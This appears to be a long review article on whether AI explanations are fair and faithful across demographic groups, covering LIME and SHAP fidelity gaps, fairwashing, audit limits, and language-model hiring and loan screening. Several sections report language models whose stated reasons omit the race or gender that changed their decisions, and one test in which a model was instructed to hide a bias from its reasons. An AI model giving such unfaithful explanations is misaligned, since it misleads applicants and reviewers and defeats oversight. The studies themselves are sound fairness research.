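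Attributions might still highlight spellings or phrases typical of the dialect, but a reviewer would have to recognise them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on misleading cues they had planted in the data. The explanations they tested were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for. Attributions also sometimes wrongly suggested that a model relied on a cue.

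Comparing error rates between dialects doesn't require a word list, but it does require correct labels. In a study by Sap and co-authors, annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning its likely dialect. If the original labels wrongly mark harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, a classifier that repeats those mistakes will appear accurate, and its measured error-rate gap will be too small.

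## Explanations that misreport the classifier

An explanation can also be wrong about the classifier. LIME's weighted sum, for example, may fit a very complicated classifier poorly. If it fits worse for one group than for another, people reviewing that group's cases have worse information.

### Fidelity within each group

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier computes. One way to measure it is to treat the explanation as a small classifier, called an explanation model, and count how often its output matches the original classifier's. Fidelity is different from accuracy, since an explanation model with perfect fidelity would repeat all of the classifier's mistakes.

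Average fidelity can also hide lower fidelity for one group. Suppose an explanation model matches the bank's classifier on 95% of the 900 applicants in group A and 85% of the 100 in group B. It matches on 855 + 85 = 940 of the 1,000 applicants, so its overall fidelity is 94%. Its fidelity for group B is 9 percentage points below that average and 10 points below its fidelity for group A.

For a single decision, a mismatch means that the explanation implies a different outcome from the classifier's. The classifier might give an applicant a 45% chance of repaying and refuse the loan, while the weights in the LIME explanation add up to 55%, which would mean approval.

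### Fidelity gaps in four datasets

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured these gaps for predictions of income, passing the bar exam, death in intensive care and recidivism. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset with the protected feature left out. They explained each classifier with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of model that imitate the whole classifier: a decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

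The table gives the fidelity gaps for the neural networks, in percentage points. For the bar exam, which has five racial groups, the figure is the average gap over all pairs of groups.

| Prediction | Groups | LIME | GAM | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
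| Recidivism | Race | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The gaps vary a lot, and some are too small to matter much. The largest shortfall was for LIME on the bar exam, where fidelity for the worst-explained racial group was 21.4 points below the average. With logistic regression, no gap between groups exceeded 4.5 points, probably because simple explanations fit a simple classifier better.

The worst-explained group was the largest group in 7 of the 16 combinations of dataset, classifier and whole-classifier explanation. The larger group, men, also seems to be the worse-explained one in LIME's 20.6-point fidelity gap between the sexes for income. Fidelity for the worse-explained sex was 6.9 points below the average, which implies that this sex made up about two thirds of the data, and about two thirds of the people in these census records are men.

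SHAP had no gaps when its explanations included every feature, but this was guaranteed because SHAP attributions always add up to the classifier's output. When the researchers limited the number of features, as designers often do to keep explanations short, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

A different test of fidelity does find gaps between groups for complete SHAP explanations. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) kept the five features with the highest attributions fixed and made small random changes to the rest. If the classifier's output changes a lot, the explanation has missed something important. The gap was significant in 11 of 36 combinations of dataset, classifier and explanation method, including three of the six that used SHAP. Seven of the 11 involved neural networks. Across all their measures of explanation quality, including how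 stable and how short the explanations were, 18.5% of 162 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Most comparisons showed no clear gap, but each used only five repetitions, which is too few to detect small gaps.

### What reduced the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues tried several remedies, but none worked in every case. In one, they fitted each LIME explanation twice, giving extra weight the second time to the cases the first fit got wrong. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but the evidence was weak, and gaps of one or two points remained. Balancing the groups in the data used to fit the decision trees mostly did not help and in one case made the gap much larger.

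Making the classifier itself fairer had a bigger effect. When the researchers retrained the bar-exam network to reduce its demographic parity gap from 14 to 9 points, the decision tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 to 0.8. However, the gap in how closely the tree's ranking of candidates matched the classifier's rose slightly, from 5.8 to 7.0. Reducing the parity gap to about one point produced a network that predicted a pass for more than 99% of students, which made it easy to imitate but of little use.

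The researchers also tried removing features that carried information about the group. On the intensive-care data, they kept ten features that revealed little about a patient's sex, and the gaps fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. On the bar-exam data, the remaining features were so uninformative that every classifier gave all students the same prediction.

### A simulated admissions officer

To estimate how much fidelity gaps matter, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who sees a prediction of whether each applicant will pass the bar exam, with an explanation. No real person took part. The simulation used these chances that the officer decides correctly:

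| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Classifier is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

The figures for good explanations come from another study, by Bansal and co-authors, in which people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. The researchers chose the figures for poor explanations themselves, as reasonable guesses.

In the simulation, average fidelity stayed at 85%, but fidelity was up to 15 points higher for one sex and 15 points lower for the other. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in the officer's accuracy between men and women. The researchers calculate that this could mean over 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a typical year.

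That result follows almost directly from the table. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, replacing a good explanation with a poor one lowers the officer's accuracy by about 2.5 points (0.95 × 2.8 − 0.05 × 3.0). Even the largest fidelity gap in the simulation, 30 points between the sexes, produces a gap of only about 0.8 points in correct decisions.

The table also implies that poor explanations would improve decisions about any group for which the classifier is wrong more than about 48% of the time, because they make the officer more likely to catch a mistake. The illustrative bar-exam classifier misclassified 72% of Black men, so by these figures they would be better off with poor explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation relies on strong assumptions and that studies with real users are needed.

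### Whether an explanation preserves the group gap

Someone might try to judge a classifier's fairness from its explanation model, for instance by comparing how often the explanation model approves each group. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) say in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* that an explanation preserves group fairness if a measure such as the demographic parity gap is nearly the same for the explanation model as for the classifier.

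Fidelity does not guarantee this, because the direction of the mismatches matters. If an explanation model matches the bank's classifier on 95% of group A and 85% of group B, it could have any of these approval rates:

| Mismatches | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the classifier itself) | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Too few approvals in A, too many in B | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
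| Too many approvals in A, too few in B | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Errors in both directions, cancelling out | 65% | 35% | 30 points |

Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the explanation model misstates the parity gap by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors. Within each average, errors in opposite directions cancel. LIME's 20.6-point fidelity gap for income is less alarming by this standard, because the average errors for men and women differed by only 0.8 points. The explanations would have given nearly the right gap in average predicted probability, even though they were wrong about many more individuals of one sex.

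The 2021 paper shows by example how an explanation can misstate a rule without anyone intending it. A classifier approves majority-group members who score above 5 and minority-group members who score above 6. The minority makes up 27% of the population. LIME's explanation puts the cut-off for everybody close to 5, which is nearly right for the majority. A minority applicant who scores 5.5 is refused, but the explanation implies approval and doesn't show that the minority has a higher cut-off.

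A weighted sum could represent both cut-offs if it included the group, by adding one point to the score of everyone in the majority and requiring a total above 6. The problem in this example is the explanation's single cut-off, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge may result from LIME's preference for short, simple explanations. They also used the COMPAS recidivism data to test a version of LIME that penalizes misstating the parity gap, and they describe the results as promising. The method needs a lot of access to the classifier, so it would suit a developer better than an outside critic.

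### Findings from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have found quality gaps in explanations of text classifiers and in written summaries of attributions. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (*Gender Bias in Explainability*, 2025) tested six attribution methods on five language models, all small by current standards. They compared explanations for sentences about women and men on seven measures, four of which concerned fidelity. The difference between genders was significant in 72.4% of 5,040 runs, and in 54.8% it was also at least 0.2 standard deviations.

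These percentages are much higher than the 18.5% from 2022, partly because of the tasks. In two of the four datasets, the model had to identify the gender in a sentence, so the gendered words determined the answer. Gaps were less common when the models predicted recidivism. The researchers also trained two models from scratch on pairs of sentences that were identical except for gender, and more than 80% of those runs still had significant gaps. Biased training data therefore cannot be the whole cause, and the researchers think the explanation methods contribute.

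Language models can introduce further errors when they turn attributions into prose. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the SHAP values behind unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law-school admission. The models wrote an explanation for each person. Sometimes they were also given the person's protected features, and sometimes a false value, such as the other sex. The classifiers did not use these features.

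Some groups got less faithful explanations because certain feature values led the language models to write plausible but false explanations. For example, a model might give a small savings balance as a reason for refusal when its SHAP value had favoured approval. If small balances are more common in one group, that group gets more false explanations. Using a more faithful language model removed the gap between groups.

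When their input included protected features, the language models also gave shorter or more negative explanations to some groups, typically those with a history of discrimination. Withholding these features mostly solved that problem but not the first one, so Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend auditing the written explanations separately from the classifier and the SHAP values.

When a language model is the classifier, the reasons it writes for a decision may omit the real cause. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the quality of such reasons also differs between demographic groups.

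### Trust in a classifier whose explanation leaves out race and gender

An explanation with high fidelity can still mislead people about which features a classifier uses. If two features always go together, an explanation based on one of them will perfectly match the predictions of a classifier that uses the other.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested how this affects trust. They built a classifier to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. It was 83.3% accurate and explicitly used race and gender. One of its rules labelled an African American man risky if he did not pay rent. The participants, whom the researchers describe as domain experts, were law students who all said they had at least some familiarity with bail decisions.

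The researchers asked 47 students which features such a classifier should use. The students most wanted to leave out race and gender, and to include previous jail terms and missed court dates. Later, 41 of them each saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Display | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust it |
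|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's actual rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The researchers report that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw the last explanation as when they saw the actual rules. That ratio is imprecise because only about ten students saw each display. The percentages would fit eight students out of nine and one out of eleven, in which case one more student trusting the classifier after seeing the actual rules would have halved the ratio. A difference that large would still rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.001 with those counts), whereas the difference between 70% and 88% easily could.

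The students' trust depended on which features they saw. A judge who followed the rules in the last explanation would make the same decision as the classifier in 98.2% of cases. Yet 88% of students would deploy the model after reading one set of rules and 9.1% after reading the other. The students had no information about how the decisions affected each group, and neither did the people who judged the 93.7% accurate bar-exam classifier with the help of accurate but irrelevant facts.

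These explanations were lists of rules for the whole classifier, so the result may not carry over exactly to explanations of single decisions. The students knew that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this warning did not stop them from trusting the classifier. Being able to ask questions might help more. Another six students could explore different explanations, including ones broken down by race and gender, and only one trusted the classifier.

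A provider can deliberately produce misleading explanations, a practice called fairwashing. Popoola and Sheppard argue that this risk is inherent in every method that explains a classifier after the fact, rather than limited to occasional attacks.

### Why outsiders struggle to check explanations

If a provider has a reason to mislead, somebody else needs to check its explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that checking them can take far more data than an outsider is likely to have. Their auditor has a random sample of cases, with the classifier's decision and the explanation for each, but cannot look inside the classifier or submit invented cases to it. Rejected loan applicants could assemble something similar by pooling their letters from the bank, with help from applicants it approved.

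The proof treats each explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to hold within a region of similar cases. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refuses everyone whose debts exceed half of their income and who has held their job for under a year. The auditor checks whether the bank also refused other applicants who fit this description. If 2% of applicants fit, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. If only one in a million fits, the sample will probably contain nobody except the applicant who received the explanation, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the bank had invented the rule.

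An auditor can check the explanations given enough cases, and the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region. With too few cases, whatever method the auditor uses, there is some classifier and set of explanations for which the estimate of how many explanations are wrong will be incorrect at least a third of the time.

The region an explanation covers tends to shrink as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which a weighted-sum explanation must either be wrong about at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is one person in nine with three features and less than one in a billion with 20.

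This is a worst-case result for a particular kind of auditor. The researchers think that rules covering many people, in data with few features, can still be audited. The proof assumes that at least one feature varies continuously, as income roughly does. It covers methods such as LIME but not SHAP, because a SHAP explanation does not correspond to a clear region or rule. Passing the audit would not make an explanation trustworthy, since the bail explanation that left out race and gender matched the classifier very well.

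Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend an independent auditor with more access, perhaps to the full model and its parameters or to the training data. They leave open how much access would be enough. Even permission to submit invented cases should help, because the auditor could then create many applicants within one small region instead of waiting for real ones. The auditor would still need to know which invented applicants were realistic, and to be sure that the bank was using the same classifier for its real customers.

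Measuring group bias directly, without explanations, can take much less data. An auditor who knew each applicant's group could use the bank's decisions on 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B to estimate the 30-point gap in approval rates with a standard error of about 5 points.

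## Language models that screen job applicants and give their reasons

An employer can use a language model as a classifier by giving it a job description and a résumé and asking whether to interview the applicant. The model can also give its reasons in plain English, so a recruiter does not have to interpret a chart of attributions. But the reasons may leave out the applicant's race or gender even when changing it would have changed the decision.

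### How written reasons differ from attributions

Attributions from LIME or SHAP may have low fidelity, but they are based on outside measurements of the classifier. A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates its decision, by producing likely text one word or part of a word at a time. Nothing in this process checks whether the reasons match what influenced the decision.

Asking for the reasons before the decision does not remove the problem. Text that a model generates before its answer, called a chain of thought, can affect the answer, but the applicant's name is still in the input and can influence both. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked separately "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes produced coherent arguments for answering yes to both. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026)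 points out that the reasons can also change between runs on the same input.

Much of the research on this problem starts from a 2023 paper by Turpin and co-authors, who gave models ambiguous questions about two people. The models sometimes chose according to a social stereotype and did not mention it in their explanations. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) used the same kind of question and found that explanations consistently left out people's identity, however much it affected the answer.

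*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. With the genders swapped and nothing else changed, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. One explanation for choosing the younger woman cited her problem-solving skills, and one for choosing the older woman cited her life experience. None of the explanations gave gender as a reason. Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, as these do, and unsound if it cites something that had no influence.

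### Two résumés that differ only in the name

Suppose a model screens the same invented résumé twice for an IT job, once under the name Lakisha Baker and once under Emily Baker. The applicant has an engineering degree and managed computer networks in the army for 12 years. The model recommends interviewing Lakisha because "twelve years of network management and team leadership would transfer well to this role". It rejects Emily because "her experience is almost entirely military, and she lists no work with cloud systems".

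Both reasons are accurate and relevant to the job. A recruiter who read only one would have no cause for suspicion. Someone who read both would see an inconsistency but could not be sure the name caused it, because the model might also give different answers to the same résumé under the same name.

Repeating the comparison with many résumés separates the effect of the names from this random variation. The table gives invented results for 1,000 résumés, each submitted once with a Black-sounding name and once with a white-sounding one.

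| | Interview with white-sounding name | Reject with white-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with Black-sounding name | 360 | 60 |
| Reject with Black-sounding name | 20 | 560 |

The model recommends interviews for 42% of the résumés with Black-sounding names and 38% with white-sounding names. This gap of 4 percentage points comes entirely from the 80 résumés that received different decisions under the two names. If the names made no difference, those 80 should split about evenly. By McNemar's test, a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

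Even then, nobody can tell which decisions the names changed. If random variation accounts for about 20 differences in each direction, about a third of the 60 résumés that did better with a Black-sounding name would have done so by chance.

The gap is the signed average of individual unfairness, and it is also a demographic parity gap between two groups with identical qualifications. It is not an error-rate gap, because the test does not establish which applicants would have been good at the job.

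Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the experiment that made it well known, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

### Large gaps and no mention of race

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on paired résumés and checked the models' written reasons. They used 111 real résumés from people in information technology and changed the names and pronouns to suggest that the applicant was Black or white and female or male. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4, and four smaller open models. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination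 is illegal.

With a simple prompt, the models had almost no gap. The researchers then added realistic details, including the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the employer was Meta and the models answered only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points.

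Asking for a chain of thought eliminated the gap in the three commercial models, but it returned when the prompt also said that only about the top 10% of applicants should get an interview. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The language about diversity on Meta's careers page might have explained the direction, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted it.

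Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also examined a setting in which Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision depended on which name was attached. None of the reasons given for those decisions mentioned race or gender as a factor.

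One of these résumés belonged to an IT specialist with a military background. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model described the core skills as "transferable" and recommended an interview "despite some format issues". When the name was Todd Baker, it counted the format and the military background against him and recommended rejection. Both explanations listed similar strengths and weaknesses but gave the weaknesses different weight, which a reader could not detect by checking the facts against the résumé.

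The instructions against bias may have discouraged the models from mentioning race, so a different prompt might have produced more revealing reasons. The prompts also lacked a detailed job description, which left the models largely free to decide what counted as a weakness.

A human recruiter might not correct the gap. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a résumé-screening experiment in which 528 people worked with simulated AI systems that had racial preferences. Participants followed even moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time.

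Removing names is not enough to prevent the bias. In another test, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. College is a proxy feature here, like the women's colleges in the loan experiment. The colleges may also differ in reputation, although the researchers chose them to be broadly comparable.

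### Changing how the model represents race and gender

Karvonen and Marks found that instructions did not reliably close the gaps, so they changed the models' internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists separately over texts that signalled a Black person and texts that signalled a white person. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that roughly corresponds to race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

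Suppose the white average is at 4 along the race direction and the Black average is at −2, so the midpoint is 1. While the model reads a résumé, the researchers move every piece of text to 1 along that direction in every layer and leave the other directions alone. The model then has much less information about race to use.

In the four open models, this reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked for the college test, although the researchers had found the directions using separate artificial texts that included no résumés. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the colleges, not only responding to the colleges' reputations.

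The change also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of applicants whom Gemma-3 12B recommended for interview from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered Mistral Small's share from 39.7% to 32.9%, so an employer might have to adjust the number of interviews afterwards. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer using a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have.

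### Searching for unstated biases automatically

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to look for race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search so that nobody has to list the possible biases first. It has four main steps:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect decisions.
2. Another model makes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it.
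3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons, and McNemar's test checks whether the decisions differ more in one direction. The threshold for significance is stricter when there are more features to test.
4. A further model reads the reasons in the pairs with different decisions. If at least one explanation cites the feature in more than 30% of those pairs, the search discards it as a stated bias.

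The researchers applied this to seven models and three tasks, with 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table gives the number of models with at least one unstated bias of each kind.

| Task | Favouring women | Favouring racial or ethnic minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| University admission | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

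The gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points and averaged 3.4. The largest racial gap was in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. In one example, a janitor in Ohio reports an income of $156,564. When the application describes him as Caucasian, the model describes the income as suspiciously high for a janitor, raises possible fraud and rejects the loan. When the application describes him as African American, the model describes the same income as a "strong income level" and approves the loan. Explanations mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where ethnicity changed the decision.

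The search also found biases that a test for only race and gender bias would miss. Two Gemma models were more likely to approve loans for people who wrote formally, and QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job did not require Spanish. Some of these features could be proxies for a group, but Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether a preference is unfair.

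To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased and to keep the bias out of its reasons. The method found 34 of 40 such biases. Its most obvious weakness is that a model that rewrites an application to change one feature may accidentally change others. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested features for this reason. The job test also covered only software engineering, so the preference for women might be different for nurses or chief executives.

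### When the reasons do reveal something

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in its reasoning much more often than the other models did. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of ordinary applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In one note, it described an applicant called Shanice as probably from an underrepresented minority. In university admissions, its reasoning sometimes counted this in an applicant's favour, which is useful evidence for a reviewer. In loan decisions, it tended to call demographic details irrelevant, a claim that would be reassuring only if a paired test confirmed it. Grok also had unstated racial biases in the hiring task.

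*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the chain of thought and bias in the output was below 0.6 in most cases. Biased reasoning is therefore a warning sign, but a model can still give a biased answer when its reasoning shows no bias.

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested whether explanations help to predict a model's other decisions. They gave a second model one case and the first model's decision about it, then asked it to predict the first model's decision about a similar case. They compared its accuracy with and without the explanation:

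gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not work out from the decision.

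Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. However, when the subject was people's incomes, explanations were no more misleading about cases that differed in sex or race than about other cases.

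These results are compatible with the hiring studies. If names change 4 decisions in 100, an explanation that correctly describes the role of skills and experience will still help predict most of the other 96. It can therefore be a good guide to the model in general without revealing the group bias.

### More reasoning and more changed decisions

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models were less consistent when they used reasoning to predict income, recidivism and credit default. Across 41,404 pairs of records that differed only in sex or race, the two records got different predictions in 1.7% of pairs without reasoning and 8.6% with it. The extra text occasionally made the bias visible, as in one pair where the chain of thought contained openly gendered reasoning.

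But the added differences did not consistently favour one group. Reasoning widened the gap in demographic parity in four of the nine combinations of model and task, narrowed it in four and left one about the same. The gap never changed by more than 3.5 points. Changing any one word early in a long chain of thought may change the reasoning that follows. Replacing an irrelevant detail in the same records would show how many of the changed predictions were related to sex or race.

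*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on CVs with different demographic cues. Changing the cues altered the shortlist about as much as rerunning the model on the same CVs did, and less than rerunning did for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Differences between models and between questions

The direction of hiring bias has changed over time. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles and allowed only yes or no answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points ((953 − 443) ÷ 24,024). None of the later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. In the selected results below, positive gaps favour white or male applicants.

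| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The gaps for GPT-5.4-mini are small enough to be due to chance, but the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair until the prompt became more realistic.

The preferences seem to come largely from post-training, when developers train a model to follow instructions and human norms. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after this stage and found that the advantages for women and Black applicants grew about fivefold. In the full study of 29 models, post-trained models selected women 13% more often than identical men and Black applicants 8% more often than identical white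 ones. They selected disabled applicants 6% less often, so a test limited to race and gender could miss a group that the models treat worse.

A model can also favour different groups depending on the question. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for 2,484 applicants, each with female and male versions of the same career. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. Some of this gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. But in some models, changing only the name, title and pronouns raised the estimate.

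The format of the test also matters. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found almost no overall difference between Black and white job applicants, whether models rated them one at a time or ranked them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of the 36 planned comparisons in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which covered hiring, lending and medicine, was significant after correction. It also reports that switching between rating and ranking had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

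A model may give applicants unequal reasons even when it makes the same decision about them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* illustrates this with two equally qualified applicants whom a model rejects. The model tells the one with a white man's name which experience he lacks and that he could be reconsidered. It tells the one with a Black woman's name only that she does not meet the requirements, which gives her less to correct or contest.

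### Making the decision match the reasons

Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision instead of seeking a more complete explanation. Their method prompts a model for a decision with reasons, removes from the input every detail the model did not cite as a reason, and prompts it again. If the model rejected Emily Baker without mentioning her name in its reasons, it would make the second decision without seeing her name.

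This method reduced the number of hidden influences on Qwen3.5-27B from 12 to 6 on questions designed to provoke social stereotypes. It did not reduce them for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, whose reasons mentioned different details each time it answered. The method also keeps any detail that the reasons mention. If a model justified an interview by citing an applicant's work for the Howard University alumni network, the college would stay in the résumé and could still reveal the applicant's race.

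## Showing people the group disparity itself: parole and job-matching experiments

Attributions, what-if statements and a language model's stated reasons each concern one decision, but group bias is a pattern across many. An alternative is to count the decisions for each group and show people the result. In the bank example, a loan officer could read that the classifier wrongly refuses 40% of good borrowers in group B and 5% in group A.

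Two experiments from late 2026 showed people the disparity between groups. The parole experiment reports that this made their decisions fairer, but the number of decisions they made could account for nearly all of that result. The job-matching experiment found that most users could tell which group was worst served, though few understood the measures well.

### A chart of bias beside each recommendation

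In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole. Half were African-American and half Caucasian, with equal numbers of women and men. Everyone made decisions in three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI system's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the system's ethnic bias.

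The criminal histories came from the same Florida data that Dodge and colleagues used. The researchers copied each history so that it appeared under both races and both sexes, and added a name, an age and a photograph. Half of the candidates in every group had later reoffended. The groups therefore had identical records on average, and no difference in reoffending could justify treating them differently.

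The chart had a dashed red line whose position gave the size and direction of the system's overall bias. Horizontal bars showed how much each feature contributed to it, and pointing at a bar brought up a description of its practical effect. The bias was the gap between racial groups in how often a denial of parole was correct:

gap = (share of denials that are correct, majority group) − (share of denials that are correct, minority group)

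Daish and colleagues propose a way to calculate the bars for a real classifier by shuffling one feature at a time:

contribution of a feature = gap − average gap after shuffling that feature

Suppose 80% of a classifier's denials are correct for white candidates and 60% for Black candidates, a gap of 20 points. To find the contribution of prior crimes, the researchers would randomly shuffle the number of prior crimes among the candidates, run the classifier again and recalculate the gap. If three shuffles gave gaps of 7, 8 and 9 points, the average would be 8 and the contribution would be 20 − 8 = 12 points. If shuffling age widened the gap to 25 points, the contribution of age would be −5, because age had been narrowing the gap.

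The contributions do not have to add up to the total. The method could also understate the effect of proxies. If two features carry the same information about race, the classifier can still use one while the other is shuffled, so both may appear to contribute little.

The experiment had no classifier, so the researchers generated the charts' figures at random instead of using this method, then sorted the charts into high and low bias. They also fixed the recommendations in advance so that "grant" and "deny" appeared equally often for people who had reoffended and people who had not, which made the advice right exactly half of the time, whatever the chart showed. This let the researchers tightly control what participants saw, but it meant that neither the advice nor the chart could help anyone identify who would reoffend.

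### The reported gains in fairness

Overall accuracy barely changed. Participants judged 60.2% of candidates correctly on their own, 59.4% with advice, and 59.8% with advice and the chart. But the researchers report that denials became more accurate, with averages of 45.3%, 53.5% and 62.8% correct, respectively.

The 45.3% of denials that were correct is hard to reconcile with the 60.2% accuracy. Because half of the candidates had reoffended, accuracy above 50% requires more correct denials than mistaken ones. Across the 384 decisions that participants made alone, there must have been about 39 more, so more than half of the denials were correct. The lower figure is an average of individual participants' percentages, and it may depend on how the researchers handled people who denied hardly anyone. The percentage is undefined for a participant who denied nobody, and counting it as zero would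 lower the average most in the condition with the fewest decisions.

Daish and colleagues measured fairness by calculating the gap between groups for each participant, such as the difference between the participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates. They used five measures, each compared by race and by sex. All ten average gaps were largest when people decided alone and smallest when they had the chart. Seven of the ten differences between conditions were significant after a correction for multiple tests.

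The researchers say it is unclear why charts with no useful information made people fairer. It is also puzzling that the gaps between women and men shrank about as much as the racial gaps, since the charts concerned only ethnic bias. Another puzzle is that the gaps shrank even when participants had only the AI's advice, which was no better than a coin toss and did not mention bias.

### What chance alone would produce

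A simpler explanation is that participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with advice and the chart. The researchers doubled the number each time so that every type of candidate would appear with every type of advice and chart. Each participant therefore judged 4, 8 and 16 people from each racial group, and the same numbers of each gender.

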